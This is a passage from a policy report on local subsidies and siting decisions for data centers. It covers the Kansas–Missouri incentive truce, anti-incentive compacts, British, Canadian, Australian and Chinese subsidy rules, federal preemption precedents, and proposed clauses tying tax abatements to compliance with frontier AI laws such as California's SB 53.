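The truce seems to have worked for a few years, then broke down over the most attractive targets, sports teams. In 2024, after voters in Jackson County, Missouri, rejected a stadium tax, Kansas legislators created incentives for sports teams, and Missouri made a counteroffer. Missouri's truce law expired in August 2025, and the Kansas City council repealed the city's part of the truce the next month (KCUR's *Kansas City, Missouri, pulls out of 'border war' truce* (2025)). That December, the Kansas City Chiefs, the area's football team, announced a move to Kansas. *Olathe taxpayers will fund most of Chiefs headquarters* (Mays, 2026) reports that, under the agreements, taxpayers will provide up to $180 million of the cost of the team's $300 million headquarters and training center, which the Chiefs will use for $10,000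 a year. Kansas officials say that the truce never covered the teams.

The insurance broker Lockton then agreed to leave Missouri for Leawood, Kansas. Johnson County Post's *Chiefs, Lockton deals signal crumbling of ‘border war’ truce* reports a $150 million package from the city of Leawood. Tuohey's *The Border War Truce’s Predictable (and Predicted) Problem* describes a Kansas package of $125 million, which may overlap with the city's. Lockton expects to move about 1,500 jobs and add about 500. Governor Laura Kelly argues that Kansas is paying only for the expansion, which the truce allowed. Tuohey, who works at a Missouri think tank, had warned in 2019 that a growing company could use a few planned hires to claim this exception. His warning is hard to test in Lockton's case because only the company knows whether it would have hired those 500 people anyway.

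No neutral office could settle that argument, and neither state had promised to compensate the other for a breach. The truce also would not have covered a new data center, because a new center moves no existing jobs across the border. If two states agreed to require model testing in every data center deal, they would need a clearer standard for violations than "net new jobs" and an outside party to apply it.

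### Interstate compacts

A compact is a formal agreement that states enact as law, so it can bind them more firmly than a governor's order. Since 2019 a bipartisan campaign has promoted a compact to stop states from luring away each other's companies. Tax Notes (2021) reported that five states considered bills in 2019 and fourteen in 2020, and that none enacted one, although Utah's House passed its bill. Kim (2023) wrote that one state had passed the bill but didn't name it, and may have meant Utah.

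Pat Garofalo, who helped with the campaign, told Tax Notes that incentives persist because they are "very good politically". Kim's explanation for Kansas City is similar. A governor who signs a compact gives up announcements and ribbon cuttings, and the savings go to taxpayers who may never connect them to the compact.

The bills now in legislatures would affect data centers differently. New York's would stop member states from using incentives to lure existing headquarters, factories or other developments from one another, according to LegiList's *A 1090*. It would not stop two members from bidding for an unbuilt data center. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Agreement to Phase Out Corporate Incentives Compact Act* (2026) goes much further. As soon as two states had joined, it would ban subsidies for "a specific industry or company" and subsidies to attract a new facility. A sales tax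 exemption reserved for data centers would almost certainly violate it.

The Rhode Island version would put its first members at a disadvantage. If only Rhode Island and Connecticut joined, neither could subsidise a data center to compete with Virginia, which could continue its own subsidies. Companies could choose from many states outside the compact. A legislature would not join unless it wanted to end its own exemption, which it could do without a compact.

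The bill addresses the problem that ended *Cuno* by letting any taxpayer in a member state go to court to make that state's attorney general enforce the ban. But it sets no penalty and does not require the company to repay the subsidy. Researchers at the Mercatus Center, who advised sponsors on drafting, listed penalties and a way to settle disputes among eight essentials. The bill also has no rules for how a state might leave. In *New York v. New Jersey* (2023), the Supreme Court let New Jersey quit a compact that had no withdrawal rules, so a member that wanted to bid for a large campus could probably repeal its law and do so.

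Some states have been cutting data center subsidies without waiting for their neighbours. In December 2026 Governor Bob Ferguson of Washington proposed ending the state's last tax exemption for new data centers, which would raise more than $25 million a year. Washington had already ended the exemption for replacement servers, a change his office expected to bring in $60 million a year. Robinson, in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*, reports that Ferguson also wants to ban non-disclosure agreements between public agencies and developers and make operators publish their power and water use. The legislature has yet to vote. A state with cheap power and many technology companies may be able to cut subsidies more safely than one that relies on its tax break to attract attention.

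### Britain, Canada, Australia and China

Britain left the European system and replaced it with the Subsidy Control Act 2022. A council or government department now judges whether its own subsidy meets a set of principles, such as being no larger than necessary. It must send the largest subsidies to a unit of the competition regulator, whose advice it can ignore. Competitors and others affected can challenge a subsidy in a tribunal, usually within a month of its publication, and the tribunal can order the company to repay. The Act also bans most subsidies that require a company to move existing work from one part of the country to another. An early challenge, by a recycling company that accused Durham County Council of subsidising its own waste business, failed in 2023. The new process is much faster than European approval, but it depends on someone noticing a bad subsidy and being willing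 to sue.

Britain's national government has been more directly involved with large data centers. It chooses AI Growth Zones from proposals by local areas and companies, and offers the zones help with planning permission and grid connections. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology chooses the zones and also houses UK AISI, so the people who pick the sites and the people who test the models work under one minister. But the selection criteria the department published in 2025 covered things like power, land and local benefits, not the developer's safety record.

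Canada's provinces agreed in the mid-1990s not to pay companies to move from one province to another, and kept this rule in the Canadian Free Trade Agreement of 2017. Like the Kansas City truce, the rule still leaves provinces free to compete for new investment. Enforcement is also weak. British Columbia complained in 1995 that New Brunswick had paid the delivery company UPS to move jobs there, and got no remedy.

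Most Australian states signed a similar agreement in 2003, promising to share information and avoid bidding wars. Queensland, one of the more aggressive bidders, stayed out. The others renewed the agreement in 2006, but it seems to have lapsed about five years later. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, Australia's federal government promised national principles for data center developers on subjects such as energy and water.

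China's central government is strong but has still struggled to control local subsidies. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered local governments to end tax breaks that they had no authority to offer. It suspended the campaign within months, after the order unsettled investors who had relied on those promises. A regulation that took effect in August 2024 bars local governments from giving particular companies tax breaks, or selective rewards and subsidies, without a basis in national law or the State Council's approval. Officials first review their own policies, under the market regulator's supervision, and the rules allow exceptions for national security and technological progress. Data centers could easily qualify, and mayors whose careers depend on growth have a strong incentive to decide that they do.

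### Subsidies with a safety duty attached

China has also used subsidies to enforce a national policy inside data centers. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2025 that the government had told data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. It was unclear from the report whether the rule applied nationwide. The rule was apparently meant to reduce China's dependence on American suppliers, so it was a security rule of a sort, but it did not address the dangers of AI models.

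It does show that a central government can attach a condition to local money that applies to the computers in a data center. Chips suit this kind of rule unusually well because an inspector can see who made them and removing them takes time. By contrast, a developer can replace a tested model with an untested one in minutes without visibly changing the building.

Europe could link subsidies to safety through the general principle that the Commission cannot approve aid for an activity that breaks EU law. Koenig and Graf include this among the tests that aid for data centers would have to pass. The Court of Justice applied this principle in 2020, when Austria challenged Britain's support for the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station. Austria lost, but the Court agreed that the Commission must refuse aid to a nuclear project that violates EU environmental law.

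The AI Act is also EU law. If a frontier developer asked for aid to build a data center and had failed to protect its models against theft, as Article 55 requires, a competitor could argue that the Commission had to refuse. The Commission might answer that the subsidy was for a building and the violation concerned a model, though that answer would be weaker if the building's own security were at fault. No case seems to have tested the argument, and it would not apply to aid that falls under an exemption or to a landlord with no duties under Article 55.

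These are the closest examples, but agreements and laws that limit subsidies are nearly always about money and jobs. None of the American ones requires a company to promise anything about the safety of its product.

### Why some limits held

| System | Check before payment | Consequence of a forbidden subsidy | Covers a new data center? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU state aid rules | European Commission, unless exempt | Company repays with interest | Yes |
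| US limits on tax-exempt bonds | Bond lawyers, with possible tax audit later | Interest becomes taxable | Yes |
| British Act of 2022 | The body giving the subsidy | Company may have to repay if someone sues | Yes |
| Chinese regulation of 2024 | The local government itself | Higher officials can order a correction | Yes, with broad exceptions |
| Kansas–Missouri truce | None | None | No |
| Rhode Island's compact bill | None | Lawsuit to make the attorney general act | Yes |

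The European rules and the American bond limits have lasted for decades, and in both systems the authority that decides is not competing for the company. The European Commission is not trying to attract Apple's jobs, and the Internal Revenue Service has no stake in which county gets a factory. By contrast, Kansas and Missouri had to judge their own compliance while they competed for the same football team. China's central government could have been a neutral judge, but it also wanted the growth that local subsidies were supposed to produce.

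The stronger systems also penalize subsidy recipients. Apple had to pay regardless of what Ireland wanted, and investors would lose the tax exemption on a bond that broke the rules. This gives a company and its lawyers a reason to check a deal before signing it, which is cheaper than having a government look for violations afterwards. Minge's tax would have worked similarly.

Advance notice matters most for projects that are hard to undo. When the Court of Justice decided Apple's case, the first of the two tax rulings was 33 years old. A government can still recover money after that long, but a safety test that a developer should have done before running a model is much less useful once the model has been in use for years. A safety condition would therefore depend more on an early check than a subsidy rule does.

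Europe's system also benefits from complaints by competitors. A data center company that loses business to an illegally subsidized rival has a motive to report the subsidy and knows enough to explain it. But if a county quietly left out a safety condition, a competing company would probably be pleased, because it would expect the same treatment at its own site. The people the condition protects live all over the country and would not know that the county was supposed to ask for it.

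## Where has a national regulator taken over the safety of locally sited facilities?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, decides whether a nuclear reactor is safe enough to run and keeps inspectors at the plant, so people who live nearby do not depend on their county to ask about radiation. Federal agencies also judge the safety of mobile phone masts and interstate gas pipelines, but Congress left local governments much more power over masts than over pipelines. In Grand Forks, North Dakota, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, local governments acted on a wider danger that no federal body had the authority to stop.

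| Facility | Who judges safety | Who decides on the site | What a state or local body may not consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant | NRC | NRC, but the state can also refuse | Radiation safety |
| Mobile phone mast | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Local zoning body | Radio emissions within federal limits |
| Interstate gas pipeline | Transportation Department | FERC | Almost anything, apart from a few federal permits that states issue |
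| Interstate power line | State regulators, with federal reliability standards | The state, with FERC in reserve | Nothing, but FERC may be able to override a refusal |
| Grand Forks corn mill | No federal body had jurisdiction | City | Nothing specific to national security |
| Cambridge DNA laboratories | National Institutes of Health, then also the city | City | Nothing specific to research safety |

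### Nuclear power

Nuclear technology was a federal monopoly until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build reactors under federal licence. States already regulated electric utilities, and Congress let them continue. The Supreme Court set out the division of federal and state authority in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). The federal government controls safety and the "nuclear" aspects of a plant, while states decide whether they need more power, what kind of plant should supply it, how to use the land and what customers pay.

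The case concerned a 1976 California law that stopped the state from approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of spent fuel. Two utilities sued. The Court agreed with them that a state may not ban new reactors, even temporarily, because it thinks them unsafe. But California said its concern was economic, because without a disposal site spent fuel would fill the storage pools, reactors might have to shut down, and costs would be impossible to predict. The Court accepted this explanation and upheld the law.

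The utilities suspected that the law's stated purpose was a pretext. The legislature had passed the law as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure with a similar ban that openly cited the threat of harm to people and land. Voters rejected the measure. The Court declined to look for the legislature's true motive, partly because legislators vote for the same law for different reasons. It also thought this would be pointless, since a state that wanted to stop nuclear construction could refuse each plant on economic grounds.

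A state commission can justify such a refusal on cost alone. Suppose a utility wants to build a 1,000-megawatt reactor for $10 billion. If its customers must pay 8 percent of that cost each year and the reactor runs 90 percent of the time, construction alone costs them about $101 per megawatt-hour. Fuel, staff and maintenance might add $30. If a gas plant could supply the same power for $60 per megawatt-hour, the reactor would cost customers about $560 million more a year, or $280 each for a utility with 2 million customers. The commission can refuse on those figures even if the NRC has licensed the reactor, because a federal licence permits a utility to build but does not oblige it to. The commission can also count the uncertain cost of storing spent fuel, even though the state may not regulate the fuel's hazards.

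A state that approves a nuclear plant can't then add its own radiation safety rules. Minnesota tried to limit radioactive discharges in the early 1970s, but a federal appeals court struck down the limits. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), however, the Supreme Court held that federal safety regulation does not stop juries from awarding punitive damages under state law for radiation injuries.

Courts have since disagreed about whether a state's motive matters. Virginia bans uranium mining, and a company that owned a deposit there argued that the state's real concern was radiation from processing the ore and storing the waste, which the NRC regulates. In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), six Supreme Court justices upheld the ban because the NRC's authority begins only after uranium leaves the ground. Three of them warned judges against looking for hidden motives, while the other three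 thought a state's purpose could matter when its law touched something the NRC closely regulates, such as building a reactor. Hammond (2019) concludes in *Virginia's Moratorium on Uranium Mining Is Not Pre-empted* that the proper role of motive is still unsettled.

If Congress gave a federal agency the same exclusive authority over the safety of AI models, a county could presumably still refuse a data center over noise or traffic. It is less certain whether a court would uphold the refusal if the commissioners had spent the hearing discussing biological weapons. Economic grounds for refusal would also be weaker than they are for reactors, because a utility's customers pay for its reactor, whereas a data center's owner can offer to cover its own costs. In Saline Township, DTE predicted a net benefit to its other customers, which left Michigan's utility commission little economic reason to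 refuse.

The nuclear regulator took time to develop too. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, has a milder version of this conflict between promotion and oversight. The comparison fails mainly because a state that turns down a reactor avoids that reactor's radiation, while turning down a data center does not keep AI models out of the state.

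### Mobile phone masts

Local governments have more say over mobile phone masts, because the Telecommunications Act of 1996 left siting to them. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2022) describes the limits on that power. Local governments must decide on applications within a reasonable time, put any refusal in writing and support it with substantial evidence. They may not discriminate unreasonably between companies that offer equivalent services. A company can challenge a refusal in court within 30 days.

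The law bars local governments from refusing a mast over the "environmental effects" of its radio emissions, but only if the mast meets the FCC's limits. Before construction, the company works out whether the mast would expose people to more than those limits. If not, the company needs to do nothing further about emissions. If so, it must prepare an environmental assessment, and the FCC decides whether to allow the mast and on what conditions. According to the FCC, the ban covers local decisions based "directly or indirectly" on emissions.

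Judges examine a local board's reasons more closely here than the Supreme Court did in California's case, because the 1996 law expressly forbids boards from refusing a site over emissions. *T-Mobile Northeast LLC v. Loudoun County Board of Supervisors* concerned two sites in Virginia. At one, the county board had cited emissions along with several valid objections. The trial judge ordered the county to issue the permits instead of letting it decide again, because he expected it to use the valid objections as a cover for its objection to emissions. The county won on the other site, a church bell tower, where it had not cited emissions. An appeals court upheld both results in 2014. Officials who worry about emissions therefore have an incentive not to mention them and to cite other objections, such as the effect on the view.

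Some residents of Santa Fe, New Mexico, argued that the ban violated their First Amendment right to petition the government because it kept the city from acting on their health complaints. The appeals court rejected this argument, holding that the residents were free to complain but that the Constitution did not guarantee success. They also argued that "environmental effects" did not include effects on human health, and asked the Supreme Court to consider the point, but it declined to hear the case.

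The FCC adopted its main exposure limits in 1996. In 2021 a federal appeals court found that the agency had not adequately explained why it was keeping them despite evidence of harms other than cancer. Local bodies still had to accept the limits while the FCC reconsidered its reasoning. A similar law for AI would carry a greater risk of holding local bodies to an outdated standard, because models gain new abilities within months and Congress or an agency could take much longer to replace a federal test.

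An engineer can also check whether a mast complies by taking a meter reading nearby. The reading depends on the equipment at that address and stays roughly the same until the company changes it. No instrument at a data center would measure a model's ability to help with a cyberattack in this way. An evaluator has to test the model itself, and the result doesn't depend on where the data center is.

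### Gas pipelines and power lines

A gas pipeline has to cross every county on its route, so a single refusal could stop it. Under the Natural Gas Act of 1938, a company needs a certificate from FERC to build an interstate pipeline. FERC decides whether the public needs the line and where it should run. Since 1947 the certificate has also let the company take private land along the route, with compensation. The Transportation Department sets and enforces safety standards, and states may not impose their own on interstate lines.

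The federal certificate overrides local zoning. In 2012 the town council of Myersville, Maryland, refused zoning approval for a compressor station, which pushes gas along a pipeline. FERC approved the station that December. A federal judge ruled the following year that federal law overrode the town's zoning, and the company built the station.

States kept some power through federal environmental laws, which let them refuse certain permits. PennEast, a company planning a 116-mile pipeline from Pennsylvania to New Jersey, won a 2021 Supreme Court case that let it take land belonging to New Jersey. It abandoned the project about three months later because it still lacked state environmental permits, including one for water quality.

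Congress has been more reluctant to override states on power lines, although they also cross many jurisdictions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federalism and the Electricity Markets* (2025), states had sole authority over siting, except on federal land, until the Energy Policy Act of 2005 gave FERC backup authority. The energy secretary could designate a "national interest" corridor where the grid was congested, and FERC could then permit a line there if a state had "withheld approval for more than 1 year".

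FERC read those words to include an outright refusal. In *Piedmont Environmental Council v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2009), a federal appeals court disagreed. The majority reasoned that withholding approval is a continuous act that ends when the state issues a denial. A state could therefore defeat the federal power by promptly denying a permit. The dissenting judge thought the ordinary meaning of the words covered a refusal, since a state that has refused a permit has not granted it.

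In its *Edison Elec. Inst. v. Piedmont Envtl. Council* filing, the Department of Justice pointed out that the ruling oddly left FERC able to override state conditions that made a line uneconomic, as the 2005 law allowed, but not a state's refusal to approve the line. The government nonetheless asked the Supreme Court not to take the case, partly because it doubted that the appeals court had jurisdiction to review FERC's interpretation of the law.

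In 2011 another appeals court threw out the only two corridors the Energy Department had designated, and the federal agencies largely gave up on the power for a decade. Congress amended the law in 2021 to cover state refusals expressly. FERC then updated its regulations, and in December 2024 the department moved ahead with three proposed corridors. It dropped all three in August 2026, citing the concerns of local communities among other reasons (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Announces Cancellation of Three Proposed National Interest Electric Transmission Corridors*, 2026). That left FERC with no corridor in which it could overrule a state's refusal.

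A permitting bill introduced in the fall of 2026 would have abolished the corridors and let FERC approve a line wherever it served the public interest, according to *Senate permitting bill would expand federal role in transmission siting* (DiGangi, 2026). That would bring the rules for power lines much closer to those for gas pipelines. The Senate passed an amended bill on November 19, and Congress had sent it to President Trump by December 2, according to *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump* (Patel, 2026).

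Some people expect the federal government to treat data centers the same way. A Bloomberg Law report reproduced by Bracewell (2026), a law and lobbying firm, mentions gas pipelines and power lines as precedents for overriding local bans. Scott Segal, one of the firm's lobbyists, told Bloomberg Law that data centers were "too important" for the country not to build.

The power line precedent is weaker than it looks, because a data center does not need a continuous route. If one county refuses, the company can usually build in another, so Congress has less reason to override the refusal. Two decades of trouble over power lines also suggest that a law to override counties would have to cover refusals, delays and conditions that stop a project, and would have to work even if a later administration lost interest in it. If the new law copied the 2005 law's rule on conditions, a county could still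 ask for model testing as long as the project remained economically viable.

Neither system would address AI risk by itself. FERC approves a pipeline's route, but the Transportation Department regulates its safety. An agency with power to approve data center sites would still need another body to assess the models.

### Grand Forks and the corn mill

Grand Forks at first supported a plan by Fufeng, a Chinese company that makes food and feed ingredients, to build a $700 million corn mill there. The city announced the project in November 2021. Fufeng bought about 370 acres some 12 miles from Grand Forks Air Force Base, which handles drones and satellite communications, and opponents feared that the site could be used to spy on the base. The city council could weigh jobs, roads and water, but it had no means of investigating espionage.

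In 2022, Fufeng submitted its land purchase to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury. CFIUS reviews foreign purchases for national security risks, and the president can block a purchase or order the buyer to sell. That December, CFIUS concluded that it had no jurisdiction. Fufeng was building a new plant, not taking over an American company, and the committee's power over land purchases applied only near certain listed sites and did not yet cover Fufeng's land.

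In late January 2023 Andrew Hunter, an assistant secretary of the Air Force, wrote to North Dakota's senators that the mill presented "a significant threat to national security". The Air Force had no legal power to stop it. But the mayor, Brandon Bochenski, who had supported the mill, said the city would deny building permits and refuse to connect the site to its industrial infrastructure. A few days later the council voted unanimously to abandon the project.

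The Treasury then closed the gap in its rules. In 2023 it gave CFIUS authority to review land purchases within 100 miles of Grand Forks and seven other bases. In late 2024 it added about 60 more installations, some with a 100-mile radius and others with a one-mile radius. In February 2025 President Trump said his administration would seek stronger authority over "greenfield" investments, which are new facilities like Fufeng's.

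CFIUS has also dealt with a computing facility. In 2022 MineOne, a company with Chinese owners, bought land within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Cheyenne, Wyoming, and used it to mine cryptocurrency. CFIUS learned of the purchase from a member of the public, and in May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne to sell the land and remove its equipment. The order concerned the owners, the equipment and the distance to the base, and CFIUS did not need to assess any AI model.

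The Grand Forks case suggests that a local government can act on a national judgement without any expertise of its own. The council acted on a single Air Force letter that gave the public almost no evidence, so it had to trust the Air Force. The city could also stop the mill from operating by withholding permits and utilities. It is unclear whether the refusal would have survived a lawsuit. A data center developer that had already obtained a settlement like Saline Township's would be in a much stronger position to sue.

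The danger from the mill, unlike that from an AI model, came from its location. The Air Force would probably not have objected to the same mill 300 miles away, so refusing the site removed the threat to the base. The comparison with AI works better for the security of the building, for example if a state-owned foreign company wanted to own a site that held an American developer's model files.

### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

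In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In June the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, published safety guidelines that bound researchers who received NIH money but not private companies that paid for their own work.

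Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings, and in July the city council asked for a three-month pause on the riskier experiments, which it later extended. The city set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, a panel of residents who did not work in the field, including a nurse, a doctor, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. Over several months they questioned scientists on both sides of the argument.

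The panel recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with a few additions such as closer monitoring and community members on the committees that oversaw laboratories. The council adopted the recommendations the following month as an ordinance that applied to everyone doing this research in Cambridge, whether or not NIH paid for it. The city had turned a condition of federal funding into local law without having to do the scientific work itself. Congress considered bills on the subject in 1977 but passed none, so no federal statute blocked the ordinance.

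The feared epidemics did not happen, and NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years. The ordinance did not drive the industry away. Biogen, an early company in the field, opened in Cambridge in the 1980s, and the city became one of the world's main centers for biotechnology. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology probably contributed more to that growth than the ordinance, but predictable rules may have helped.

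This is the most encouraging case for anyone who wants counties to deal with AI safety. Eight or so laypeople learned enough about a technical dispute to reach a decision that most scientists could accept. But they had a published federal standard to adopt, while the results of CAISI's tests are secret and the federal government has no binding standard for frontier models. They also had a personal reason to spend months on it, since bacteria that escaped from a Harvard laboratory would have reached their own neighbourhoods first. And Harvard's scientists could not easily take their work elsewhere, whereas a company choosing a data center site has more freedom.

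### Running a model far from where it was trained

Reactors, masts, pipelines, mills and laboratories create most of their danger where they stand. A frontier model can create most of its danger elsewhere, because its developer can copy the finished files to other sites. If the files totaled 2 terabytes, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send them in under half an hour. If the developer published them, anyone with suitable computers could run the model, and no later decision by a county or a utility commission would recall the files.

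Controlling data center sites works better for overseeing how AI models are trained than how they are used. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, long enough for an inspector to visit. But developers can spread a run over several campuses, and they often improve a model afterward with training that needs much less computing capacity. A rule that covers only the largest campuses could therefore miss some of the training that makes a model dangerous.

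The FCC's rules for phones are a closer comparison than its rules for masts. Before a company can sell a phone in the United States, it must show that the design keeps the radio energy absorbed by the user's body below a federal limit. The approval covers every copy of that design wherever its owner takes it, and counties have no role in it. A pre-release test of an AI model could likewise cover every data center that later ran it. But someone who downloads a model can train it further and remove its safeguards, while a phone's transmitter stays much as the manufacturer built it.

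## Which arrangements could connect local deals to national safety bodies?

Counties have no part in approving phones, and Congress could leave them out of AI safety in the same way. To use its bargaining power for AI safety, a county needs either a way to learn what safety bodies know or a legal consequence that follows from their decisions. Six designs would provide one or the other, and most have a precedent in a law or bill on another subject. The closest precedent, a January 2025 executive order that set AI testing terms for data centers on federal land, lasted six months.

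### Notice of large deals

The least burdensome arrangement would require a company seeking a large concession to notify a national office before the local vote. The notice would name the site, the power it needs, its owner and operator, and any frontier developer the company expects to use it. The office could reply with facts that a township board would struggle to find, such as whether the developer had registered in New York or paid a fine in California. The office would also keep a record of the site's address.

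Congress would have to put this duty on companies. *Printz* bars it from giving tasks to local officials, although the Supreme Court left open whether a law could require them only to pass on information. But a state can order its counties to send the notice.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a similar bill in July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026) would make operators of data centers of 25 megawatts or more report to the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency, or to a state that chose to collect the reports. An operator that knowingly failed to report would owe up to $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, which is about a tenth of 1 percent of the cost of the equipment at Saline. The bill would also void any non-disclosure agreement that prevented reporting.

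As written, the bill would do little for AI safety. Its questions cover water, electricity, backup power and the distance from neighbouring property, but not whose models the site will run. The first report is due only 180 days before opening. At Saline, that would have been after the township settled the lawsuit and the utility commission approved the power contracts. To influence a deal, the report would have to arrive weeks before the first vote.

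Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposed a wider monitoring scheme in July 2025. The Energy Department would run an AI Data Center Monitoring Initiative with FERC, the Interior Department, NIST and state energy offices. It would gather existing figures on energy use and develop new ones on community effects, health, competition and how much of the capacity companies use. Federal and state incentives, including leases of federal land, would depend on reporting. Ray worried that companies would build too much and leave other customers to pay for idle power plants. She wanted the initiative to have no regulatory function. NIST is CAISI's parent agency, but the proposal does not cover AI models.

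A company could get around a notice rule by splitting a campus into buildings of 24 megawatts, filing under an unfamiliar subsidiary or reporting that it had no AI customer yet. To address the use of subsidiaries, the AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes that companies receiving federal support be required to name their ultimate parent, the operator and the end users, and that regulators count all affiliates as one company. Under that rule, Oracle would have had to name OpenAI at Saline. But a notice would not stop anything by itself, and CAISI has a small staff, so it would need a reason to read it.

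### A standard clause in local deals

A county could also write the connection into the deal. Its support would depend on the developer's compliance with a frontier law that someone else enforces, so nobody in the county would have to judge a model. This needs no act of Congress, only enough freedom under state law to add terms to an abatement. A first draft might read:

> If a court or agency finds that a frontier developer whose models run at the Site has violated California's SB 53, the County may suspend the tax abatement until the violation ends.

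The clause is easiest to apply when the developer owns the site, as OpenAI plans to in Effingham County, Georgia. If California's attorney general won a case against the developer, the county board could read the judgment and vote to suspend the abatement.

Even then, the wording has faults. If the violation was a late incident report, it ended when the developer filed the report, so the suspension would last no time. The attorney general might also settle the case for a payment, without any court finding that the developer broke the law.

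The company signing the deal may be a landlord, with the developer as its tenant or, as at Saline, its tenant's customer. The clause still applies because it covers the models at the site. But the landlord would lose its tax break over something it could not prevent, which would concern its lenders. It would probably make the tenant promise to repay any lost abatement, and a tenant like Oracle would want the same promise from OpenAI. The developer bears the cost if every company in the chain gets that promise. But if the developer is the only customer big enough to fill the building, it may refuse, and the landlord would then bear a penalty that does not deter the developer.

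If a building has many tenants, the county could make a suspension fairer by limiting it to the part of the abatement that matches the developer's share of the site's power. A developer using 10 of 200 megawatts would then put 5 percent of the abatement at risk.

The phrase about models running at the site is also too broad. If a hospital renting servers there downloaded a published model, the county could suspend the abatement over a violation by the model's developer, even if that developer had no dealings with the site.

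Models trained elsewhere are less of a problem because SB 53 puts its duties on the developer. The county never has to trace where a model came from, and a developer could not protect its abatement by keeping the offending model at another site. The draft would not reach a developer that trained a model at the site and moved out before anyone discovered the violation, or a foreign developer that California could not effectively sue.

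A better version covers most of these cases:

> The County may suspend the tax abatement for one tax year if a frontier developer pays a penalty for violating California's SB 53, or a law that replaces it, and at the time of the violation the developer owned or had contracted for computing capacity at the Site, directly or through others. The Owner must tell the County within 30 days after a frontier developer begins using the Site.

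This clause should rarely drive a project away, because it costs nothing to a developer that obeys the law. Suppose the abatement is worth $20 million a year, slightly more than Saline's, and the developer expects a 2 percent chance of a penalty each year. The clause then costs it an average of $400,000 a year. Choosing a rival county without the clause would save the developer only that much, and getting power a few months sooner would usually be worth far more.

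The clause has much more force once a violation occurs. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and losing a year's abatement would raise the total cost to about twenty times that. This could encourage prompt reporting. But California depends on companies to report their own incidents, and the larger penalty could also lead a developer to fight every case or persuade itself that a borderline incident didn't need a report.

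Once the clause was in the contract, a county would have some reason to use it, because suspending an abatement brings in tax revenue. At Saline, though, about 70 percent of the tax in the original request would have gone to state and local education, so the township's gain would be smaller. The board might also hesitate if the company was about to propose an expansion.

Few counties are likely to adopt the clause unprompted. *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers* (Cobler and Keemahill, 2026) reports that 53 local tax agreements for 34 data centers guaranteed 465 jobs, or more than $2 million in lost tax per job. Roughly half the agreements had no job requirement. Local governments that leave out a job requirement, which would help their own residents, have even less reason to add a clause that mostly helps other people.

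### Federal benefits withheld from projects without set terms

The CHIPS Act already makes a federal benefit depend on a local one. Under the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives*, a chipmaker that wants federal money must show that it has "been offered a covered incentive", but it need not have received the incentive. The definitions in the U.S. Code's *Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors for America* require the offer to come from a state or local government for a plant within its territory. They include training grants and land concessions, and set no minimum value.

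The Commerce Department checks that the offer exists, but the law does not regulate what the local government asks for in return, so it gives a county no new reason to set conditions. It may even weaken the county's bargaining position, because the company can get the offer it needs from another county.

The law's repayment rules are a better model for AI safety because they cover what a company does far from the subsidised plant. For ten years, a recipient and its affiliates may not significantly expand chipmaking in China or other countries of concern, with exceptions for older kinds of chips. The recipient must tell the Commerce Department about any such expansion it plans. The department has 90 days to decide whether the plan breaks the agreement. If it does, the company has 45 days to prove it has dropped the plan. If the company fails to do so, the department must recover the whole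 grant, unless the two sides agree on measures that reduce the risk to national security. A similar agreement could cover a developer's models wherever it trained or ran them.

Representative Bresnahan's bill would regulate the contents of a local deal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Local Control Protection Act* (2026) went to the Ways and Means and Judiciary committees on June 11. According to PRIA's *Local Control Protection Act*, a bill-tracking service's summary, the bill covers projects of 20 megawatts or more and counts nearby sites under common control together. To claim the federal tax credit, a developer would have to publish an enforceable agreement signed by the local chief executive. The agreement would have to cover local taxes, the burden on roads, water and other utilities, and noise and environmental monitoring. It would also need a plan for hiring local workers, with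 yearly updates during construction. The bill treats related companies as one taxpayer, so a developer couldn't avoid the rule by claiming the credit through a subsidiary.

The list names subjects but sets no standards for them. If Congress added AI safety to it, one vague paragraph might satisfy the tax authorities. The financial stakes are also unclear. Federal tax law has no credit specifically for data centers, and the summary does not suggest that the bill covers the first-year deduction for servers, which could be worth about $800 million at Saline. If it did, a mayor's signature would be worth more to the company than the township's whole abatement, and some mayors would ask for a lot in return. Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* calls the chance of any of these data center bills passing slim.

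Bresnahan's bill would protect local bodies only from lawsuits in federal court, and only where the body voted on the record and gave written findings. The Office of Rep. Rob Bresnahan's *U.S. Rep. Bresnahan introduces federal data center legislation amid proposals across NEPA* gives public health, infrastructure and community character as examples of acceptable findings. The lawsuit that Saline Township settled was in state court, so this protection would not have covered it. The bill could still have put pressure on the developer, because federal agencies could not issue permits to a company that was suing to overturn a local refusal.

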